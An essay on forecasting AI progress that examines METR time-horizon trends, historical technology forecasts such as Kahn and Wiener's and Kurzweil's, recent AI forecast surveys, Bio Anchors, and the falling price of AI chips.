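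One analysis fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), measured on METR's older set of 170 tasks. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth in hours was already over. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18, presumably in minutes.

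Most of that advantage comes from how Ge and colleagues scored the fit. They chose the logistic curve that minimised squared error in the horizon itself, while METR's line minimises error in the horizon's logarithm. A 20% miss is 24 seconds for a model with a two-minute horizon and 24 minutes for one with a two-hour horizon. After squaring, the miss on the two-hour model counts 3,600 times as much. The logistic curve therefore fits the last few models closely and is barely affected by the others, which makes it a weak guide to seven years of growth.

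Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also point out that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that some of their models have more parameters than METR's. They call continued exponential growth plausible and describe their work as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal". They are less cautious in their abstract, where they argue that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons".

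The paper's more interesting proposal splits progress into two parts. A model's base ability comes from its size and training data, and newer models multiply that ability by reasoning at length before they answer. If both parts follow S-curves, reasoning can keep the total growing after base ability has slowed. The fitted midpoints are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper also proves a general version of the argument. When several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, growth continues until the last midpoint and then stops, but its percentage rate falls each time another curve flattens. To keep the rate constant, inventors would have to keep adding new curves, much as they did with aircraft engines until 1976.

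### What later models did

The single logistic curve failed quickly. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint. GPT-5 appeared two months after the midpoint and had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above four and a half hours. In December 2025, METR had already published a result close to that ceiling for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 models. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about five for Opus 4.5.

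METR had enlarged its task set in the meantime, which complicates the comparison. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the fitted ceiling by the same percentage would still put it at only about seven hours.

Cotra, who works at METR, also underestimated progress. In January she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March she considered this much too conservative. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

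That result also counts against the two-part model, whose forecast stayed close to METR's old exponential until July 2026 and then levelled off. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level gives a horizon of about seven hours by July. In the model, reasoning is past its midpoint by then and base ability is well past its own, so the horizon could do little more than double after that, to about 14 hours. A working week of about 40 hours is far above that, even if the new tasks make horizons look 50% longer.

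In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander treats the February paper as one of several cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would level off. His other examples include the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that a country's falling birth rate would level off, even as the rate kept falling at the same pace. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects to assuming that it will do so just when someone happens to be analysing it. He argues that anyone who predicts a plateau should either model the causes of progress or explain why the trend should end sooner than its age suggests.

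The doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, doesn't show that growth is still speeding up. It lies between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, and a new task set can by itself change a doubling time. The evidence rules out the ceilings fitted in February much more clearly than it rules out a modest slowdown since then.

### Can the tasks still measure the newest models?

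A slowdown would be hard to see because the newest measurements are the least precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of about 3.6 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. The true trend could have paused for several months without METR being able to tell.

The interval is so wide because, when a model solves most of the longest tasks, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. According to Cotra, 19 software tasks in the set would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR also knows less about how hard long tasks are. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks had an estimated length of eight hours or more, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of those.

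Errors in the human times affect some models' horizons more than others. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, depending on the model. An equal percentage increase for every model wouldn't change the shape of the curve, but this difference can shift one model relative to another by 15%. That is more than the 10% by which a logistic curve falls short of an exponential when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling.

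In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The task set could no longer measure the best models. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new set can measure those models, but the human times for its longest tasks are estimates, since few people will spend weeks on a timed test.

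A known unevenness in the scale makes an early plateau less likely. Nguyen and Fithian found that the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time is easier, and models passed through it first. The horizon has since kept doubling at least as fast, even though each doubling now demands more.

The exponential trend could continue for years on tasks that a computer can check without applying at the same rate to a researcher's whole job. Companies can train models by trial and error on checkable problems, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. The November tests also included tasks that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam compared estimates for the same models at 80% success and found that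 benchmark-style horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Will a trend last as long again?

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default when nobody understands what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the AI trend was seven years old in 2026, and Alexander puts the chance that it ends within two more years at 22%.

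The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment of its life. If it has lasted a years and will last T in total, then a/T is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next b years if T is less than a + b, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + b). The chance of that is

1 − a/(a + b)

If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next b years can be estimated as 1 − a/(a + b). With a = 7 and b = 2, this gives 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% when b equals a, so the median forecast is that the trend lasts another seven years.

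Alexander also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but the formula above gives an infinite average, because a few trends would last extremely long. A distribution of the same family with an average of seven further years gives a chance of 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, that the trend ends within two years. Seven years of data aren't enough to determine which distribution to use.

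The starting date matters just as much. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and mentions GPT-1, which he dates to 2017, as an alternative. His own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. METR's doubling times are shorter for models since 2023 and shorter again for models since 2024, so the count might properly start in either year.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of a change within two years |
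|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 years | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life is also doubtful. People start to argue about a trend once it has produced something striking, so they rarely look at one in its infancy. They are therefore more likely to be seeing a trend late in its life, and a two-year forecast should be less confident than the formula implies.

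AI Impacts examined 11 long technology records and found that periods of progress lasted 20 years on average. If such a period were equally likely to end in any year, whatever its age, the chance of it ending within two years would be about 10%. But the records were mostly of physical technologies with long histories.

Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance, and AI is not entirely such a case, since forecasters know roughly what data centres cost and how fast companies are building them. The rule also estimates when a trend will change but not in which direction, and the most recent changes in METR's trend made it steeper.

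## How past technology forecasts turned out

Hindcasting tests formulas against past cost data, but most published forecasts name an invention and a date. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a famous set of such forecasts in *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, and slightly under half arrived on time.

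### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each of the 100 forecasts on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scale, which ran from 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 ("What?") for an absurd one. About 45 forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

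The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years, excavation and mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with under about 50% in each of the other eight fields, including health, materials and aerospace. Albright attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and lower costs let more people experiment with it, which helped the trend continue.

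This is compatible with Farmer and Lafond's finding that fast-improving technologies are also the most erratic, because Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted whether something would exist by 2000, not exactly how well it would perform. Fast progress makes the date of arrival less sensitive to mistakes about what an application requires. If a forecaster underestimates the required performance by a factor of ten, a technology that improves by 40% a year makes up the difference in about seven years, while one that improves by 5% a year takes 47.

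The computing forecasts may also have been easier, because many companies already used computers in 1967, while no human had ever been put into hibernation. Muehlhauser points out that there is no poll of other experts from the time to compare with the list, so it is hard to know how obvious each forecast seemed.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser rejects the milder reading that they merely thought most of the innovations had a good chance, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities and describes them as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to chances of 17% to 83%, so each of the 100 likelier innovations should have had a chance above 83%. If those chances had been right, more than 80 of the innovations should have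 arrived, but 45 did. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of the answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

### Larger samples

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues looked for patterns across many forecasters in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the work began as a study for the US Department of Defense and covered 310 forecasts whose outcomes the researchers could verify. They recorded nine attributes of each forecast, such as its method, its time horizon and where it appeared, and compared these with whether and when the predicted event happened.

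Only the forecasting method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. A 2012 extension with 1,055 verified forecasts confirmed both results. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though the reason was not clear from the data.

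Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a similar approach to forecasts at least ten years ahead, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know how far to trust such forecasts, chose the source documents. These documents contained 761 usable forecasts, but the researchers could establish the outcomes of only 435.

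A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. A prediction made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each, and its last column covers only events that happened.

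| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event happened at some point | Average error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending a measured trend | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Mathematical models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10 years |

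Extending a measured trend had the highest success rate, though the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with scenarios and expert opinion. Mullins concludes that every method did better than guessing, but expert opinion had a lower success rate than guessing. The statistical test showed only that this shortfall could be due to chance.

Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 report by the research institute RAND, so the poor result may reflect that report more than expert opinion in general, especially since Fye and colleagues found experts good at predicting whether events would happen. Accuracy also varied widely among documents that used the same method. Among those that extended measured trends, 68% of the forecasts in a NASA study of space technology were right, compared with 20% in a United Nations study of agriculture. In Kahn and Wiener's book, 12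 of 32 forecasts (38%) were right, not far from Albright's 45% despite the different rule.

The success rate did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for more than 20 years. But a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine, so the similar rates do not show that the forecasts were equally precise. The sample also had no short-range forecasts, which had been the most accurate in the earlier work.

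Neither Mullins nor Fye and colleagues found that forecasters generally predicted events too early or too late. However, dates can be compared only for events that happened, and 44% of the events in Mullins' main sample had not. A forecast of an invention that never arrives was too optimistic, but the comparison of dates leaves it out. The forecasters could therefore have been too optimistic overall, even though their dates for the events that happened were as often late as early.

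### Ray Kurzweil and his judges

Even careful researchers have to interpret old predictions. Mullins reports that 41% of the verified forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation. Scores can also vary greatly depending on the judge, as they did for the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil.

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for that year and scored 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The often-repeated claim that he was right 86% of the time comes from this count. Earlier in 2010, he had counted 108 predictions in the same book and scored 102, or 94%, as correct or essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

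Other judges gave Kurzweil much lower scores. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated about 30% of them as true. The blogger Dan Luu scored a different set of predictions and judged 7% correct. He used a Wikipedia list that an admirer of Kurzweil had cited along with the 86% figure.

Near misses explain little of Kurzweil's disagreement with the other judges. They add only 8 percentage points to his score, which would still be 78% without them. There is also a reasonable case for counting them. Kurzweil argues that his book made predictions by decade, so an event that comes a year or two late should not count as an error. In June 2009, for example, nobody could buy a telephone that translated speech, but by December translation apps were popular on several kinds of phone. Anyone who had planned for such a product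 would have found the forecast useful. Under Mullins' rule, a ten-year forecast can also miss by three years.

Most of the disagreement is about wording. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he scored this as correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He argues that a music player is a computer and is personal, and that judges should not apply today's marketing categories to old predictions.

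In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small. John Rennie points out in the IEEE Spectrum article that if the spread of smartphones and tablets is generously counted as fulfilling this prediction, it was already true in 2005, when similar devices were on sale. A prediction that is already true when made gives no information about the future. The 1964 RAND report similarly predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942.

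Strict scoring can distort the result too. If four statements all depend on one that fails, a judge can count one error or four. A percentage also means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were, since some correct statements are trivial. Kurzweil predicted that long-distance traffic would use intelligent roads but that local roads would still be mostly conventional, and the volunteers had to give him credit for the second part. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and mostly bets against other people's rash ones.

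People who already know the outcome are poor judges of how hard it was to predict. When readers discussed the volunteers' results, one said it was obvious that China would become a powerful economy. Another replied that China's growth could have stalled at any point, as Japan's did.

Comparing predictions by the same author from the same book avoids some of these problems. The volunteers rated about 30% of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions as true, but *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), a similar exercise, rated only 12% of his 20-year predictions as true and 50% as false. One commenter noted that several of the failed software predictions, such as glasses with live captions, had come true late, within the last few years.

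Luu found that all the futurists he drew from a Wikipedia list had poor records, including accuracy rates of 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. He thinks many of them failed because they applied one big idea, such as Kurzweil's exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially. Forecasts that extended measured trends did well in the larger studies, but Kurzweil did not always measure the trend first. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual increase at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with growth mostly steady or slowing.

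Kurzweil had much better data for computers, including a century-long curve of computing power per dollar. But Luu recalls that chip engineers already expected Dennard scaling to end, after which smaller transistors would no longer bring the old gains in speed. The curve alone could not have shown that this would happen. The more accurate predictors in Luu's review, such as the programmer Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their fields in depth. However, Luu chose them from memory and may have remembered them because they were right.

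### A survey of forecasts for 2025

Short-range forecasts about AI are easier to score because many concern benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The group was therefore more inclined than most people to expect fast progress.

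| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
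| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some respondents expected slow progress on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Some expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90%, reasoning that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores start to climb, but the scores fell short.

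Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%. Only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, though, and they may have been the more careful ones. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, found much worse overconfidence in his own survey. On a question about programming contests, people's 90% ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could contain the outcome.

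Revenue was the largest miss, and only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual figure. The error came partly from the starting value, which was a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $6.4 billion a year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple annually, but even tripling the later figure gives only $19 billion. The forecasters had a measured trend to extend, but growth sped up and revenue rose nearly fivefold.

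### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026 and found that most errors were underestimates. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. What they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

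In August 2025 Todd, who writes about AI, joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, but less so than the median respondent in the survey that Epoch AI analysed, who expected 40% by the end of 2025.

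Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

Measuring success rates on the scale log(p / (1 − p)), as METR does, corrects the second mistake. At the end of 2025, a forecaster using that scale to extend the rise from 2% in late 2024 to 41% a year later would have predicted roughly 90% by September 2026. But OpenAI's model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release, and starting the trend at 24% gives a forecast of only about 55%. A better scale would have helped, but the record was so short that the forecast depended mainly on the starting point.

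Forecasters misjudged mathematics most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027 because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

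Other forecasts were too low by smaller amounts. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

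These misses are correlated. When AI progress speeds up, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all tend to be too low at the same time, so a long list of misses may come from a single mistake about the pace. AI experts have not always underestimated progress, either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions that 352 AI scientists made about six years before ChatGPT and judged them "just right" overall. Anyone who now raises every AI forecast to correct for the recent errors is assuming that progress will keep exceeding expectations.

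### From what works to what people use

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those years with the outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself, and the predictor's expertise made little difference to accuracy.

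Kahn and Wiener forecast that nuclear explosives would be used for excavation. The method was feasible, since American engineers had already blasted a huge crater with one in a 1962 test, but it never became an ordinary way to dig. In Mullins' sample, forecasts about the economy had the lowest success rate, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population.

The AI forecasts partly fit this pattern. In the 2025 survey, the median forecasts were more accurate for benchmarks than for revenue or public concern. Revenue was about twice as high as expected, and public concern was less than a third of the expected level. However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, even though they underestimated what the models could do. Predicting little change over a short period is often safe, so these forecasts are weak evidence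 of who would have foreseen a large effect.

Measured trends gave AI forecasters an advantage like the one Albright saw in computing, but for a much shorter time. His explanation is also based on a single list of predictions, in which only computing and communication had such a high success rate. Few other cases are available to test whether a trend in a technology's capabilities also makes its uses predictable decades ahead.

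People can also respond to a technology in ways that overturn a forecast. New Space Economy cites a review of American energy forecasts from 1950 to 1980, which often underestimated how much people would improve efficiency after the oil embargoes of the 1970s. In a smaller example, respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of rated risks, so the forecast was never tested.

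## Forecasting AI from the price of computing

Some forecasters have used the falling price of computing to predict when AI will reach human level. They estimate how much computing the brain does and project when a computer of a given price will do as much. They then expect human-level AI at around that date, or some years later.

### The thousand-dollar brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. In a 1998 article he raised the estimate to 10^14 and predicted that cheap machines would match it in the 2020s.

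Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. By his account, the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

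In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He wrote that 2,000 dollars' worth of specialised chips could do 2 billion such calculations per second in 1997, and he assumed that this capacity would double every year. After 23 doublings, in 2020, it would reach about 1.7 × 10^16 calculations per second.

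Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's later one. This difference delays the date when computers match the brain by less than eight years if their speed doubles every year, and by 13 years if it doubles every 1.7 years. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to the doubling time than to the estimate of the brain's power.

Both men thought that AI would need the right software as well as fast hardware. Moravec argued that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers, so he expected the software to follow. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how to write it by studying the brain, and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

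Hardware improved roughly as Moravec expected. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, where each operation is multiplied by the number of bits it handles. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, slightly more than Moravec's second estimate, though this counts only the chips, not a complete computer. Kurzweil's figure was more than 100 times what $1,000 bought.

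The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived early. IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about 100 million dollars, reached 10^15 operations per second in 2008. A tenth of that machine would have been ten times as fast as Moravec considered necessary in 1988. Yet no AI system in 2010 was close to human level at any price.

AI improved dramatically in the 2020s, when 1,000 dollars' worth of chips reached Moravec's number, but the leading systems did not come from 1,000-dollar computers. Moravec and Kurzweil compared the brain with a computer running a finished program, but a modern AI model also has to be trained. In his earlier review *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander points out that training GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, on the kind of computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP. A machine that does 10^14 FLOP per second would need 10^9 seconds,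 or 32 years, even if it always ran at full speed. OpenAI avoided the wait by paying for many chips at once, an option neither forecast included.

### Bio Anchors

In 2020 Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report, now known as Bio Anchors, that took training and spending into account. She asked when somebody would be able to afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

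Cotra first estimated how much compute training would need. Nobody knew this, so she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, most of them based on the brain. *Biological Anchors* estimates that a human-level model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each second it runs. It assumes about ten FLOP per second for each parameter, which gives 10^15 parameters. A model with more parameters needs more training examples, and each example takes more compute if the model has to work for a long time before it gets feedback on its performance.

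A simplified version of the calculation shows how much that last factor matters. If the model needs one example per parameter and each example lasts a second, training takes 10^16 × 10^15 = 10^31 FLOP. If each example lasts an hour, it takes about 4 × 10^34 FLOP. Other anchors were based on the computation in a human's upbringing, the amount of information in the genome and all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution.

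She then forecast how much compute a developer could afford:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for how well developers use it. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given result, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy about 32% more each year. She expected the most expensive training run to cost a billion dollars by 2025. After that, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, an improvement of about 30% a year. Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 each year after 2025.

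For each future year, Cotra calculated the probability that the affordable effective compute would exceed the amount needed. It reached 50% in about 2050.

### What the forecast got wrong

Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026. He thinks that its method has held up well, since AI has improved largely because companies built huge data centres, but that the date it forecast is no longer plausible. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her own estimate to 2040.

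According to Alexander, the forecasts of spending and computing prices were close. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, which is 3.6-fold growth from more compute multiplied by 3.0-fold from better algorithms. He says the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold in total, so the actual growth factor was about three times the expected one. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 (3.0 / 1.3) of this difference. Raw compute accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3, partly because the forecasters ignored that companies would train their models for longer.

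Alexander took the figures from a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025, using measurements by Epoch AI. Crox was assessing a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Bio Anchors by letting AI speed up AI research. Crox's own figures differ slightly from Alexander's. He puts the growth of effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model.

The 2.5-fold figure fits Cotra's date better than Alexander's 3.6. Alexander says the forecast involved about a trillionfold increase. Starting in 2020, growth of 2.5-fold a year would take 30 years to reach that, until 2050. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would take 22 years, and 10.7-fold would take less than 12.

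Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 for human-level AI once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. In the report card, however, faster growth only moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also had to cut the compute requirement about 5,000-fold. He based this cut on a judgement, unrelated to the price of computing, that the AI of 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Alexander notes that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak confirmation because that opinion is based on many of the same trends.

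Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from one study. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute successive image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency improved by about 68% a year.

Cotra then lowered the rate. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like this one, but not for a transformative AI that nobody had built yet. Such an AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

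Without the adjustment, her estimate would still have been far too low. Alexander explains that measured algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten depending on the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and researchers had already made the best improvements there, but those working on the most capable models still had plenty left to make.

### What a dollar of AI chips buys

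Epoch AI has since measured the price of AI computing directly. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and two Chinese companies. Epoch counted bit-operations, so using less precise numbers raises a chip's measured performance only a little. For example, the GB300 runs six times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers, but this counts as only a 1.5-fold gain.

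An exponential fit shows that the performance a dollar bought grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a lower estimate of about 40% a year.

Progress was also very uneven. Price-performance, the computing performance that a dollar buys, rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. One Blackwell product, the GB300, offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 and accounted for over half of spending by the end of 2025. The 49% annual rate therefore depends heavily on one change of generation, but a longer comparison supports it. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was in 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year.

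Part of a chip's price is profit. Nvidia's margin is high, while Epoch AI values the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves at roughly the cost of procuring them. This helps explain why one Google chip appears to offer almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. If competition forced Nvidia to accept a lower margin, price-performance would rise without any technical progress. The study also uses advertised peak speeds, which chips often can't reach because their memory is too slow.

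### A growth account

The table shows how much of AI's growth in effective compute comes from cheaper computing, combining Alexander's figures for compute and algorithms with Epoch AI's 49%. Growth factors multiply, so it is natural to measure each one's share by its logarithm.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.49 | 17% |
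| Higher spending and longer training runs | 2.4 | 37% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.0 | 46% |
| All together | 10.7 | 100% |

These figures come from different series: the growth in compute describes the training of leading models, whereas the 49% covers all AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, including those that companies use to run finished models. The second row is what remains of the 3.6-fold growth after dividing by 1.49. The breakdown is therefore a rough guide to proportions.

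Price-performance supplied about a sixth of the growth in effective compute. If it had been flat, effective compute would still have grown about sevenfold a year. Over six years, price-performance growing 49% a year compounds to a factor of 11, while effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year compounds to a factor of 1.5 million. Anyone who projected AI's inputs from the price of computing alone would have missed almost all of that increase.

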